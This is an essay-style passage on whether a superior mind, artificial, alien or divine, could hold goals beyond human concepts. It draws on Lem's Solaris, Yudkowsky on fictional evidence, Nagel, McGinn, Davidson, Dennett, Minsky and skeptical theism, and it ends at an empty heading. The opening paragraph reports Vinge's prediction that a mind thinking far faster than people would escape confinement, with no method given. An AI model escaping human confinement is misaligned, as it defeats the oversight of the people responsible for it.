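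Vinge told the magazine Reason that we can no more imagine what follows the arrival of such minds than a flatworm can imagine opera. Still, in his 1993 essay he predicts that people could not keep a mind confined if it thought a million times faster than they did, because it would eventually find a way out. He doesn't say how it would escape, so the prediction involves unknown methods. He is less sure what to expect of "strong superhumanity", a mind that differs from ours in more than speed. He asks whether a dog's mind, run very fast through a thousand years of a dog's experience, would ever arrive at a human insight. If the essay supports the idea of goals beyond our understanding at all, it does so through this comparison, which is fairly weak evidence.

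### How Lem made the ocean incomprehensible

Lem explained his method in 2002, after reviewers described a new film of *Solaris* as a love story. In science fiction, Lem wrote, aliens almost always play some kind of game with us, usually war, whose rules we may sooner or later learn. He wanted to "cut all threads leading to the personification" of the ocean, so that contact with it could not follow a human pattern.

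Lem made the ocean in *Solaris* incomprehensible largely by withholding information. Kelvin narrates, so readers never know more about the ocean than he does. Lem notes that readers never learn which secrets some of the visitors embody. Late in the novel, the crew beam a recording of Kelvin's brain activity at the ocean, and for days nothing happens. The LitCharts study guide to *Solaris* notes that both the scientists and the reader have too little information to interpret the silence.

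Failing instruments also help keep the being incomprehensible. A single clear recording that the researchers could replay would give readers something to interpret, so it suits the author that the ocean rebuilds the apparatus. Jeff VanderMeer does something similar in *Annihilation*, whose narrator is a biologist exploring a region that an alien presence has changed. In a passage Simons quotes, she finally meets the being at the centre of the mystery and complains of her "inadequate recording equipment".

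Lem didn't always know the answers he withheld. When Kelvin reaches the station, he finds his colleague Snaut drunk and terrified of him. Lem recalled that when he wrote the scene, he had no idea why Snaut would fear a harmless stranger, and that he found out by continuing to write. He never found an explanation for the ocean, and his aim more or less ruled one out.

Readers can follow every sentence about the ocean in *Solaris*, even those about how nobody understands it, because Lem describes it in familiar terms. Geier traces much of the description to the dictionary entry for "plasma", which can mean the living substance of a cell, the fluid part of blood or an ionised gas. Lem applies all these meanings to the ocean, so it has blood-coloured foam, grows like tissue and gives off electrical impulses. Geier also finds a good deal of imagery from childbirth and female anatomy, and thinks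 Lem's experience as a gynaecologist influenced it. He argues that an author has to borrow like this, because a fictional world with no connection to ours would mean nothing to a reader.

Lem did not entirely avoid describing the ocean in human terms either. In the 2002 statement he calls it stubborn, credits it with voluntary actions, and describes how it got the attention of the crew, whom he calls little ants. It seems very hard to write about something that acts without using such terms.

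The ocean's mystery is therefore a property of the text. The neighbour who carries a ladder into the garden at five every morning has a reason, whether or not anybody finds it out, but the ocean has only the properties that Lem gave it, and there may be no hidden goal to find. Geier quotes a line Lem wrote elsewhere, that a fantastic work whose meaning is still unsettled can become "a screen on which readers project" whatever they consider important. According to HiLobrow's *Semiopunk (11)*, Lem said in 1989 that the ocean's activity seems rational but that its meaning is beyond human reach. We can accept this as part of the story because he stipulated it, but his stipulation isn't evidence about whether a real mind could be like that.

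### The case against using fiction as evidence

Even people who know that a story is invented can argue from it as if it were evidence. *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes a discussion in which somebody argued that Vinge didn't expect links between brains and computers to make people much more intelligent, because the most advanced traveller in his novel *Marooned in Realtime* doesn't seem very powerful. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied indignantly that the traveller had lost most of his hardware, then realised that neither the traveller nor the hardware existed. The LessWrong entry *Generalization from Fictional Evidence* dates the phrase to a talk he gave in 2003, and defines the fallacy as drawing conclusions about the real world from statements invented and selected for a story.

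Writers choose events that are enjoyable to read about, so if our sense of what is plausible comes partly from films and novels, we will overrate the kinds of events that make good stories. Bostrom called this *good-story bias* in 2002. His example is a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct, with no warning and no successors. Few people would want to watch it, but such an extinction may be much more probable than heroes fighting off an invasion of robots. Bostrom suggests that we correct for the bias by giving more credence to boring hypotheses and less to dramatic ones.

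The ocean in *Solaris* might simply regulate its own chemistry and notice people about as much as a forest does, but if Kelvin had established this early on, the novel would have lost its central mystery. Good-story bias is therefore a reason to give less weight to the ocean's grand mystery and more to the possibility that such a being has no goals, or has dull ones we don't know about. However, most science fiction errs toward motives that are too easy to understand. Brians tells his students that conventional science fiction poses puzzles only to solve them, and a plot about war or friendship with aliens usually needs aliens whose motives readers can follow. This makes it hard to say how far to correct for the bias, or even in which direction.

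Yudkowsky thinks that correcting for particular distortions would not be enough, because a story has to follow a single line of events and its author can't say "I don't know", even when the characters are ignorant. He illustrates this with a parody in which a hero boards an alien ship, carrying a weapon that is a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability, an iron crowbar with 20 per cent probability, and a black discus from the ruins of Stonehenge with 45 per cent probability.

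In *Solaris*, scientists have many theories about the alien ocean, and Lem never chooses between them. That is about as close as a novelist can get to admitting ignorance, and closer than most novels come. But Lem still decided that a century of research would fail, and we can't learn from the book how likely such a failure would be.

Yudkowsky also objects to starting from a story at all, even if the discussion goes on to reject it. He measures evidence in bits, each of which halves the number of possibilities. A claim that takes 100 bits to specify is one possibility among roughly 10³⁰. Someone who begins by asking whether AI will put people in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, has singled out such a claim without the 98 or so bits of evidence that would make it worth considering. Answering "no" doesn't help much, because it leaves the other possibilities unexamined.

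The question "Will AI be like the ocean in *Solaris*?" combines several separate questions. The ocean covers a planet, lives alone, never speaks and makes copies of the dead. Hardly any of these traits bear on whether a goal can be put into words.

People also tend to treat a familiar story as if it were history. When Yudkowsky says "Suppose we build a very smart AI", people reply that this led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, in the tone they might use to mention the fall of an Italian city-state. They don't think the film is true, but it comes to mind as a case when there are no real ones. *Solaris* is similarly easy to cite as a precedent for the failure of research into a superior mind, although nobody has carried out that research.

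### The case for using it anyway

Philosophers often reason from invented cases. One coherent counterexample refutes a claim that something must always be true, even if the counterexample never happened. Lem accepted roughly this view of his own books in the 1986 interview. He agreed that one could regard many of them as models of situations, and he distinguished this from sheer fantasy, such as travelling into the past to beat up one's grandfather, which is impossible on its own terms.

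A story used to show how something could happen has to be coherent only in the part that shows it, and it doesn't support any estimate of how often such things happen. Some commenters on Yudkowsky's essay tried to say when this use is legitimate. One wanted to cite a novel about an AI whose built-in morality breaks down in conditions its designer hadn't anticipated, as an example of how that could happen and not as something that had happened.

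Another commenter, who was writing a paper on self-replicating killing machines in space, suggested citing a story only where it says something directly relevant, there is a good reason to credit it, and it won't bias readers too badly. This commenter had seen fiction bias people in both directions. A vivid story makes a danger seem more probable, but some people at a talk on the subject took the danger less seriously because it reminded them of science fiction. Avoiding fiction altogether may not be safer, since a different commenter pointed out that people who read none of it often picture the future as the present with silver jumpsuits and jetpacks.

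In *Solaris*, competent people study an alien ocean for a century and can't tell whether it has a goal. That situation is coherent, and it refutes the idea that enough effort must always reveal what a mind wants. But the novel can't show that a goal beyond human concepts is possible, because no such goal appears in it. The researchers could be in the same position if the ocean wanted something ordinary.

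The novel is more useful for exposing the assumption that two intelligent species would somehow come to understand each other. Earlier writers of first-contact stories mostly took this for granted and seldom had to explain how it would happen.

### Simons on first contact

Simons sorts such stories into five types by how they deal with the problem of understanding. Some ignore it. The aliens in Arthur C. Clarke's *Childhood's End*, for instance, speak English from the start. In other stories, people shoot before they ask any questions. The two sides in Joe Haldeman's *The Forever War* fight for 1,143 years because they can't communicate. When they finally can, one side asks why the other started the war, and the other is surprised to be blamed.

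Another type relies on mathematics. In Carl Sagan's *Contact*, scientists recognise a message because it contains prime numbers, and decode plans for a machine from it that lets them meet the senders. Simons objects that there is a large gap between prime numbers and everyday conversation. He also mentions an 1894 novel by Camille Flammarion in which Martians warn people to leave Italy because a comet will strike the Vatican. Hardly anyone in the novel doubts that Martians exist or can make themselves understood, but people argue about whether Martians would know the name "Italy".

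In a fourth type, someone has a mental or mystical bond with the aliens. In Isaac Asimov's *Nemesis*, a living planet rather like Solaris talks by telepathy through the protagonist's daughter.

Lem's novels are the leading examples of the fifth type, in which the writer rejects all these solutions and assumes no common framework that would let the two sides understand each other. In Simons's view, the people in such stories can neither ask nor answer the right questions, because they lack the necessary concepts or instruments.

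Simons thinks one could draw three conclusions from this. Lem's own conclusion is fatalistic: contact is bound to fail. At the other extreme, an optimist might hope to succeed by getting beyond every particular way of thinking. The aliens in Ian Watson's *The Embedding* attempt this by collecting languages from all over the universe to combine their viewpoints and deduce the reality behind them all. Simons doesn't find this convincing, because it is unclear what a perspective without a perspective would be.

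Simons prefers a third conclusion, that people can sometimes build a framework for asking sensible questions, but that this takes work and may fail. Simons's fictional example is Liu Cixin's *Ball Lightning*, whose protagonist spends more than a decade not knowing what to ask about the glowing balls that vaporise people, until somebody suggests that they behave like giant electrons. The real example is Hans Christian Ørsted's discovery that electricity and magnetism were connected. According to the historian Friedrich Steinle, researchers at the time had no concepts for stating the results even in fairly general terms. Michael Faraday and André-Marie Ampère did much of their work through exploratory experiments, without a theory to test.

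Simons therefore thinks Lem took his pessimism too far, and this seems right. A hundred years of failure don't show that scientists would fail for another hundred, and when Lem says that the ocean "cannot be reduced to human concepts", he claims more than his scientists could have discovered.

Electromagnetism is a favorable comparison, however, because a compass needle near a live wire moves the same way every time. Faraday could vary one thing after another and trust what he saw, which the scientists in Lem's *Solaris* could not do. Historians also have more reason to write about puzzles that were eventually solved. The chance of understanding a given mind seems to depend mostly on the conditions under which people have to study it, and Lem chose those conditions for his novel.

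### Five assumptions in *Solaris*

In the novel, Lem set at least five conditions that make the researchers' task harder. He could have written any of them differently, as Hoyle did when he let his cloud learn English.

- The mind arose independently of us. No person designed or taught the ocean, so the researchers have no plans to consult and no makers to question.
- Nobody can inspect its internals. The researchers can record discharges from the ocean, but they can't follow what happens inside it between a stimulus and a response, and it interferes with the instruments they lower into it.
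- Nobody can repeat an experiment on it. There is only one ocean, and the researchers can't return it to an earlier state or try the same test on a copy.
- It shares no language or records with us. The researchers have nothing that it wrote, and all it seems to have of theirs is what it takes from the crew's memories, perhaps without knowing what the memories mean to them.
- It needs nothing from us, so the researchers have nothing to offer it or withhold from it. In a passage of the novel quoted in Fantasy Literature's *Solaris by Stanislaw Lem*, newspapers promote the theory that the ocean is a "cosmic yogi", which long ago understood that all action is futile and has kept silent ever since.

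## Philosophical arguments about minds beyond our understanding

Lem could make the ocean in *Solaris* incomprehensible by saying it was. Philosophers have argued about whether anything could really be beyond human concepts, and whether we could ever have good grounds for saying that a particular mind is. Defending the possibility is much easier than finding those grounds.

Most of the arguments are about facts, so we have to adapt them to goals. Suppose a mind wants the universe to contain more of some property, and people can't form the concept of that property. No human sentence would then state what the mind wants. If we can grasp every fact, there can be no such goals. But facts beyond our grasp wouldn't guarantee such goals, because there could be many that no mind cares about for their own sake. A monkey presumably can't grasp what an electron is, but a physicist may measure electrons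 to feed her children, and a monkey might understand that motive fairly well.

### Three limits on understanding

People may be unable to understand something simply because of a *missing concept*, one they could learn. Edward (2009) points out in *Nagel on Conceivability* that someone who has never seen snow may be unable to think of snow falling, but could do so after seeing some.

They may instead lack *time or memory*. Hofweber (2018), in *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?*, gives the example of the distance between every grain of sand on Earth and every other grain. With about 10²⁴ grains there are roughly 5 × 10⁴⁷ distances, so nobody could think the whole fact. But the whole fact is just a very long list of smaller facts that anyone could think one at a time, and a person with enough time could get through it.

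A *closed concept* is one that a mind like ours could never acquire, even with unlimited time, memory and teaching. A goal is inexpressible in the strict sense only if it involves closed concepts. Suppose the ocean wanted all the sand on its planet in one particular arrangement that followed no rule. The full description of that goal would be too long for anyone to read, but we could understand any line of it and check whether the sand matched.

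Hofweber also distinguishes what we can't represent from what we can't comprehend. We may be unable to comprehend why anything exists, but we can easily state that something does. Similarly, we can state the paperclip maximiser's goal even if we can't see the point of it.

We can also state a being's goal without knowing what it is like to have that goal. In its account of Nagel's work, The New York Review of Books describes how we could know all about the brain mechanisms of a bat's sonar without knowing at all what the bat experiences. We would still know that the bat was trying to catch moths.

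### Children who never grow up

The best-known argument for closed concepts comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's *The View from Nowhere* (1986). Nagel asks us to imagine people who stay at the mental level of nine-year-olds all their lives. They could never conceive of many things that we know, but those things would still be true if the rest of us had never existed. Similarly, there might be beings whose minds exceed ours by as much as ours exceed a nine-year-old's, and they might know things that we could never conceive of. It would be quite a coincidence if reality contained only what we can conceive of.

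Nagel argues against what he calls idealism, the view that whatever exists must be something people like us could conceive. Edward sets out the reasoning Nagel attributes to idealists. They say we can only talk about things we could never conceive by using very general ideas, such as existence or truth, and that these can't reach any further than our specific ideas of the kinds of things that exist. Nagel imagines that one of his nine-year-olds, whom he calls Realist, takes up philosophy and wonders whether there are truths that none of the nine-year-olds will ever understand. Realist would be right, although he couldn't give an example.

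In 2013 a reader of the website AskPhilosophers objected that nine-year-olds are very smart and lack only the time and information to understand Maxwell's equations, the basic laws of electromagnetism. Someone who kept a nine-year-old's brain forever but went on learning might eventually understand them. If so, the children in Nagel's example lack concepts they could still learn, and the example no longer supports the argument that beings above us could have concepts we can never learn.

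In a website answer, Maitzen (2013) asked why a brain with a finite capacity for storage and calculation wouldn't also have a finite capacity for understanding. The suspicion is reasonable, but it isn't a proof, because a finite device can have an unlimited range. A typewriter has about fifty keys and can type any sentence in English. Maitzen's clearest example is that nobody can grasp the exact mass of a car without rounding, but this reflects a shortage of time or memory rather than an inability to understand.

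Edward adds the case of a child who knows the rules of chess, watches a player resign and asks why. The players explain that the opponent could have forced checkmate in four moves and demonstrate it on the board, but the child can't follow. Tests show that the child can follow such explanations only when the position is simple, and will never do better. The child already has every concept in the explanation, such as king, move and checkmate, so the difficulty isn't a missing concept.

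In the same way, a superior being might state its goal in English without anyone understanding it. Edward doesn't say what the child's mind lacks. The child may be unable to keep enough moves in memory at once, in which case the child could at least check the claim by playing out every reply with a chess program.

### Puzzles that might have no human solution

Colin McGinn's *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989) gave the usual definition of cognitive closure. A type of mind is "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts don't allow it to grasp that property. McGinn's argument starts from biology. Minds vary as bodies do, and a monkey may be able to grasp properties that a rat can't. Each species perceives only some properties of the world, and nobody thinks infrared light is less real because people can't see it. McGinn argues that we should expect the ability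 to form concepts to have gaps as well.

To show what it would be like to have a gap like this, McGinn describes a "Humean mind", named after the philosopher David Hume, who thought that all ideas are copies of things we have perceived. Such a mind could never form the concept of an atom. It might still notice that ice melts and iron rusts, realise that something needed explaining, and stay puzzled for ever. McGinn thinks people are in this position over how the brain produces consciousness. Introspection shows us conscious states but not their link to the brain, and however closely we look at a brain, we see only tissue. He is sure that the link is natural and seems miraculous only because of how our minds work.

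The philosopher Daniel Dennett replied in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) that monkeys are not baffled by electrons, because they don't understand the question. People understand questions about consciousness well enough to be puzzled by them, so the comparison with monkeys gives little reason to think we can't solve a puzzle we can state. McGinn can cite the Humean mind, which is puzzled and stuck, but he invented that mind. The suggestion that dogs and monkeys may have such minds doesn't help much, since they show no sign of worrying about physics.

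Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, object that McGinn conflates being unable to represent an answer with being unable to find it intuitively satisfying. Physicists, for example, can write down quantum mechanics and predict measurements with it, although many of them would say they can't picture what it describes. Similarly, a superintelligence's goal might seem senseless to everyone and still be something a team of people could write down and use.

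Demircioğlu argues in *Against McGinn's Mysterianism* that McGinn's reasons for thinking people can't solve the mind-body problem conflict with his claim that it has a natural solution. McGinn himself calls the long record of failure "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive", and in *Problems in Philosophy* (1993) he accepts that his general hypothesis can't be demonstrated in the usual way. He also mentions the awkward precedent of John Locke, the 17th-century philosopher who thought the true science of matter was permanently beyond us and now looks to have been wrong.

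We might not even be puzzled by a concept that is closed to us. Hofweber (2017), in *Ineffable Facts, Deep Ignorance, and the Sub-Algebra Hypothesis, Part 2*, compares us to whole numbers that believe only whole numbers exist. Adding or multiplying whole numbers only gives more whole numbers, so nothing in that arithmetic would hint at fractions. Our sciences might similarly be complete on their own terms yet cover only part of reality. A powerful mind's goals would be less likely to escape our notice in this way, because the mind would affect the part of reality we can see, and we would at least know there was something to explain.

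### Wittgenstein's lion

Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), "If a lion could talk, we could not understand him." He gives no argument for the remark, though discussions of aliens and AI often treat it as an argument that different minds cannot understand each other. It makes more sense alongside the passage just before it, which describes arriving in a strange country with entirely strange traditions. A visitor may have mastered the language and still not understand the people. Understanding somebody seems to depend on sharing much of their way of living as well as their vocabulary.

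On this reading, Wittgenstein at most gives a reason to expect that creatures that live differently will lack some of each other's concepts, and warns that a translation may not supply them. His remark doesn't concern intelligence, since lions aren't cleverer than we are, and it doesn't imply that we can't know the lion's goals. A visitor can settle in a strange country, and a zoologist can predict fairly well how a hungry lion will respond to a zebra. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), Dennett took nearly the opposite view of the lion. He thought we could understand a talking lion but would learn little from it about ordinary lions, because a mind that could talk would be so unlike theirs.

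Elsewhere in the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein seems closer to the philosophers who deny that any mind could be entirely beyond us. He imagines people who go about ordinary activities while making sounds that seem articulate. If we gag them, their activities fall into confusion, but we can find no regular connection between the sounds and what they do, so he concludes that the sounds aren't regular enough to be called a language. Nagel counts him among the idealists for reasons like this, and Waymel (2018) defends that classification in *La question de la réalité du point de vue externe*. On their reading, Wittgenstein thought that a reality beyond everything we could think is an illusion, produced by taking words out of the circumstances in which they have meaning.

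### Whether an uninterpretable mind makes sense

The philosopher Donald Davidson developed the most thorough argument of this type. *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (Davidson, 1974) is about the claim that different people, cultures or creatures might organise the world through concepts so different that they couldn't translate each other's languages. Davidson treats having a set of concepts as having a language, so the test for radically alien concepts is whether we can translate the language.

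Davidson believes that any evidence that we can't interpret some activity in our language is also evidence that the activity isn't speech. He thinks this needs an argument, since otherwise we would just be defining "language" as whatever we can translate. His argument is that speech and belief are closely connected. People who make an assertion represent themselves as believing it, and intend to do so. We can't attribute such finely distinguished beliefs and intentions to a speaker unless we can translate the words. If we can't translate anything, we no longer have a reason to suppose that the sounds express beliefs.

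One might try to show in steps that an untranslatable language is possible. Suppose we can translate Saturnian into English, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. Davidson asks how we would know that a Saturnian was translating Plutonian. If the Saturnian told us so, we would have to wonder whether we had understood correctly.

Davidson also considers defining an alien set of concepts as one that is largely true but untranslatable. He replies with the logician Alfred Tarski's test for theories of truth. For every sentence in a language, a satisfactory theory must give a statement of the form "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white", where the second half translates the quoted sentence into the language of the theory. Davidson takes this to capture what we know about truth, and concludes that we don't understand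 truth in a language apart from translation.

Partial failures of translation are more relevant to AI, since nobody expects an AI to be unintelligible in every respect. Suppose a ketch sails past, and a friend with good eyesight says, "Look at that handsome yawl." (Both boats have two masts, but the smaller mast is in a different position.) The friend might have mistaken the boat, but he more likely uses the word "yawl" a bit differently than we do. We can work this out only by assuming that he sees roughly what we see and believes roughly the same things about it. Davidson calls this assumption *charity*, and thinks we have to make it. Until we have matched most of a speaker's beliefs with things we take to be true, there are no particular mistakes or differences to find. He concludes that we could never have good grounds for thinking that someone else's concepts or beliefs were radically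 unlike ours.

The conclusion is about what we could judge, which is different from what could exist. Davidson tries to get from the first to the second with his argument about truth, and this is where he and Nagel disagree. Nagel's nine-year-olds could apply Tarski's test in their own language and wrongly conclude that no truth lies beyond that language.

Edward complains that Nagel never mentions Tarski, and that explaining why Davidson's conclusion is unintuitive doesn't answer his argument for it. This seems too strict, because if the children could use the same reasoning with equal justification and reach a false conclusion, something must be wrong with the reasoning, even if we can't say what. A supporter of Davidson would do better to deny that the children's language is closed, since they could always add words to it. That brings back the AskPhilosophers question of whether the children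 lack anything besides time and information.

Edward also offers Davidson a way to accept part of Nagel's view. Perhaps we could translate every truth a superior being states but couldn't understand some of the translations, just as the child couldn't understand the checkmate. On this view, every goal could be expressed in our language, but some would still be incomprehensible to us.

Hofweber has a different argument that nothing is beyond our concepts. We normally assume that a phrase like "the fact that snow is white" refers to a thing, so there could be other such things that none of our phrases refer to. He thinks we have good but not conclusive reason to reject this assumption. If it is false, talk about "all the facts" only generalises over what our own sentences could state, so there are no facts we couldn't state. He accepts that this is a kind of idealism, and *Conceptual Idealism*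 (Hofweber 2018) defends a version that makes human minds specifically central to reality. He admits that this should seem somewhat absurd, given that we are slightly complicated arrangements of molecules in a vast universe. An argument from grammar has to be very secure to support such a conclusion, so we have a reason to keep treating concepts closed to us as possible.

### Goals without language

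An argument about translation may seem irrelevant to the ocean in *Solaris*, which never speaks, or to cats, which we say want things even though they can't talk. Dennett's account of goals doesn't depend on speech. He distinguishes three ways of predicting what a system will do. We can use physics, or we can assume that the system will work as its designer intended, as we do when we expect an alarm clock to ring. We can also take the *intentional stance*, which means treating the system as having beliefs and desires and predicting that it will act sensibly on them. Most people play against a chess computer this way, thinking about what it is trying to do to their queen and not about its circuits.

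Dennett holds that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being reliably predictable in this way. In "True Believers" (1981), he asks why we shouldn't then say that the lectern in a lecture hall believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants more than anything to stay there. The description fits everything the lectern does, but it doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't already predict. A thermostat is a borderline case, and Dennett is willing to credit it with a very limited sort of belief about the temperature.

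Dennett's standard leaves room for a goal that people can't express or use to predict anything, but only if some possible observer could use it to make predictions. So even if nobody can say what the ocean wants, it isn't necessarily in the same position as the lectern, because Dennett doesn't think that desires exist only for people who notice them. He imagines Martians who can predict every movement on Earth from physics alone. They could work out exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move as he orders some shares, but they would miss the fact that he could have placed the same order in countless other ways, with the same effect on the market. That pattern exists whether or not the Martians see it. There could equally be a pattern in the ocean's behaviour that people miss but a better observer could use.

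### Whether all minds arrive at similar ideas

Some people, including Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, have thought that closed concepts are unlikely because any capable mind will end up with much the same concepts as ours. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), Minsky predicts that we will be able to talk to aliens if they are willing to cooperate. He argues that every mind has limited space, time and materials. The idea of a thing helps manage space and materials, and the idea of a goal helps manage time, so evolution should produce both ideas more or less everywhere.

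Minsky adds that simple ideas have few close alternatives. He and his student Daniel Bobrow set out to examine all possible computers, starting with those that had the fewest rules. Among the first few thousand, some stopped, many erased their data, and most got stuck repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all counted, by repeatedly making a string of symbols one longer. As a schoolboy, Minsky had also spent days trying to invent an arithmetic with a third sign besides plus and minus, but every attempt either gave wrong answers or lost its signs. He concludes that any mind that searches through simple processes will find our arithmetic, because nothing else is quite like it.

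Narens (1997) grants that advanced technology requires some arithmetic, but points out that this arithmetic could consist of sums and products of particular numbers, so a species could build a great deal without the general concept of a number. Minsky's experiment concerned only very simple machines, and he expects the principle to fail at some point because complicated things can come in many versions. He describes his own arguments as "very weak".

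If these arguments work, they work best for the concepts a mind needs to get things done. Minsky concedes that aliens may have evolved so far beyond us that we can't sympathise with what they consider important. He hopes we could still talk to them about how they keep track of space and time. That would be useful, but we could understand it and still have no idea why they want what they want.

The physicist David Deutsch makes a much stronger claim in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He calls people *universal explainers*, meaning they can understand anything that any being can understand. If aliens surpassed us only in speed and memory, he argues, we could make up the difference with computers, as we have long done with pencil and paper. He thinks that saying aliens have a different kind of understanding, one we could never reach, amounts to saying that part of the world has no explanation,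 which is no better than appealing to the supernatural.

McGinn would reject that last step, because he thinks a phenomenon can have a natural explanation that people can't grasp. Deutsch uses computing to argue that people can understand whatever is explicable. An ordinary general-purpose computer can run any program, given enough time and memory, so it can do whatever any other computer can do. If thinking is a kind of computation, a person with enough paper could carry out any thought that an alien has. But a clerk who works through a program by hand needn't understand what it calculates, and the child who checks the checkmate with a chess program still doesn't see why the mate works.

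Deutsch could answer that people can also extend their own minds. But Edward notes that by "us" Nagel means beings with roughly our mental abilities, so a person who improved enough to grasp a closed concept would no longer be one of us. To that extent, Deutsch and Nagel could both be right. Deutsch's argument is strong against the claim that a shortage of time or memory is a permanent barrier, but much weaker against the claim that some concepts are closed to people as they are.

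An in-between possibility is that our concepts apply, but badly. In *Ant-Aligned Humans*, Conitzer argues that a superintelligent AI will probably have options that no person would have thought of, and that our concepts will fit these options badly if they fit at all. No human can give an example of such an option, so Conitzer writes imaginary memoirs of humans who have been aligned with the interests of ants in various ways, none of which seems completely satisfactory. Most of what a person could do is neither clearly good nor clearly bad by an ant's idea of a good outcome. If our position were similar, we might be able to state roughly what an AI wanted and still be badly wrong about what would satisfy it.

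### An ocean that alters every instrument

Suppose all we know about an ocean is that it alters every instrument anyone lowers into it. On Nagel's argument, it may want something that no human could conceive. But it may also want nothing, and alter the instruments just as seawater corrodes a steel cable. Nagel's argument doesn't help us decide which is true. Davidson's argument doesn't conflict with Nagel's in this case. It implies that we have no grounds for crediting the ocean with any wants until we can interpret some of what it does.

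Nagel's nine-year-olds are in a much better position. They presumably share most of the adults' language, and they know that adults want food, sleep and safe children. They might never grasp what a pension is, but they can see adults give up holidays for it, quarrel about it and relax when a letter about it arrives. The children have good reason to think that the adults want something they can't grasp, because they understand nearly everything around it. Davidson allows for this, saying that we can be clear about local breakdowns in translation when there is "a background of generally successful translation".

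So to say that the ocean wants something inexpressible, we would first have to understand a fair amount of what it wants. We would also need some sign that it has a mind. Minsky faced a similar question about coral reefs, which are larger than the pyramids. He answered that solving new and different problems quickly is a sign of intelligence, whereas evolution took an enormous time to build the instincts of birds and beavers. The ocean would pass this test if it rebuilt a clock within an hour so that it kept better time, and then did something equally apt to a microphone, which it had never encountered. Corrosion would affect both objects in much the same way.

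That would be evidence of ability, but we would still need evidence of desire. Suppose we already knew that the ocean works to keep its planet's orbit stable, and that it lets the orbit slip a little whenever it alters an instrument. It would then be giving up some of the stability we know it wants for the sake of something else. We would have reason to take the intentional stance towards the alterations, even though we didn't yet know what they were for.

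Next, we would have to show that the missing part has some order to it. A Saturnian interpreter might sort new instruments into those that the ocean will improve and those that it will dissolve. Suppose the Saturnian is always right and has a word for the difference, but nobody can translate the word. Davidson worried that we couldn't tell whether a Saturnian was really translating, but we could check these forecasts without translating anything. Accurate forecasts alone wouldn't show that the ocean had a goal, because meteorologists can forecast storms, which have no goals. Together with the sacrificed orbit, though, the forecasts would make it fairly likely that the ocean had a goal and that the Saturnian had understood it.

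We would still need to find out which limit was stopping us. People could study under the Saturnian and practise sorting instruments. If they eventually got it right, they had only been missing the concept, even if they couldn't define it. Most people can't define "game" either, but they use the word without difficulty. If they succeeded with simple instruments and failed with complicated ones, like the child at the chessboard, we should suspect a shortage of memory and give them computers. If they did no better than chance with even the simplest instruments after years of teaching, the best explanation would be a closed concept, though we might still be making the mistake Locke made about physics.

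The scientists in *Solaris* know that the ocean stabilizes its planet's orbit, and the way it rebuilds their equipment may be some evidence of skill. But they never see it trade one aim for another, and nobody can predict what it will do. On that evidence, they have no more reason to say that it wants something inexpressible than to say that it wants nothing.

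## Gods with hidden reasons: the argument in theology

Philosophers of religion have argued for centuries about the purposes of a mind far greater than ours. Believers in the God of Judaism, Christianity and Islam usually say he is perfectly good, knows everything and can do anything, so they must explain why he allows so much suffering. Many reply that he has reasons people can't see. Whether that reply works depends on what we can infer from failing to find a greater mind's reasons.

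The Book of Job, in the Hebrew Bible, is about a blameless man who loses his herds, his children and his health. Three friends tell him that he must have done something to deserve it. Job denies this and demands an explanation from God. God answers out of a whirlwind with questions: "Where wast thou when I laid the foundations of the earth?" He asks whether Job can loosen Orion's belt or catch the sea monster Leviathan with a hook. Job submits, and God never tells him why he suffered.

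Readers learn from the opening chapters why Job suffers. A member of God's court, the Adversary, claims that Job is pious only because God rewards him for it, and God lets the Adversary test this. God's goal is unknown to Job but fairly ordinary. One sentence would have explained it, though telling him might have spoiled the test. Job has far less knowledge and power than God, so it's unsurprising that he can't work out the reason, but humans can still understand it.

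Some believers accept that, like Job, they don't know God's reasons for their suffering. Perrine and Wykstra (2017), in *Skeptical Theism*, quote the philosopher Nicholas Wolterstorff, whose son died in a climbing accident. Wolterstorff had read the attempts to justify God's ways and found them unconvincing. He wrote "I cannot even guess" about God's reason for letting his son fall.

### Fawns, needles and fleas

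The atheist philosopher William Rowe thought that our failure to find reasons for some suffering was evidence against God. In *Friendly Atheism, Skeptical Theism, and the Problem of Evil*, Rowe (2006) revisits an example he made famous in 1979. Lightning starts a forest fire, and a badly burned fawn lies in agony for five days before dying. The fawn has no free will to misuse, and nobody can think of a good that required it to suffer for five days rather than four, or at all. Rowe concluded that there is probably no such good, and therefore that a perfectly good God, who would not allow pointless suffering, probably does not exist.

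Stephen Wykstra objected to Rowe's inference that if we see no reason, there probably is none. His position became known as *sceptical theism*, although an atheist can accept it too. He proposed a condition for saying "it appears that there is no reason". In the simplified version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism*, we can reasonably believe a claim on the basis of some evidence only if we can also reasonably think that the evidence would probably have been different had the claim been false.

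A doctor who drops a needle and sees no germs on it can't conclude that it's clean, because it would look the same with germs on it. Similarly, someone who looks into a garage and sees no dog can conclude that there isn't one, but someone who sees no fleas can't conclude much about fleas. Wykstra thought that God's reasons, like fleas, could exist without our being able to see them. He suggested that God's wisdom exceeds ours roughly as an adult's exceeds that of a one-month-old baby, who has almost no chance of working out why its parents allow it to suffer certain pains.

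Rowe replied that even if God knows of goods we can't imagine, those may not be the goods for which he allows suffering. If the goods that justify suffering come to the creatures that suffered, we might expect to notice them when they arrive. Believers can say that these goods arrive only in another life, but Rowe pointed out that this adds a doctrine to the bare claim that God exists. A dog can't understand a tax return but has a good idea why its owner is opening a tin of dog food, so Rowe seems to be right that a large gap between two minds doesn't tell us which of the greater mind's reasons are hidden.

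Wykstra's condition also had to be revised because, taken literally, it would rule out much of our ordinary learning from experience. Suppose a nursery reports that a child has slept at every nap time for three months. Her parents can reasonably infer that she is asleep at nap time today, yet the record of earlier days would be the same if she were awake. Wykstra and Timothy Perrine therefore restated the condition in terms of probability. In their version, it must be reasonable to think that the evidence would have a probability below one half if the claim were false.

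### How much of value we know

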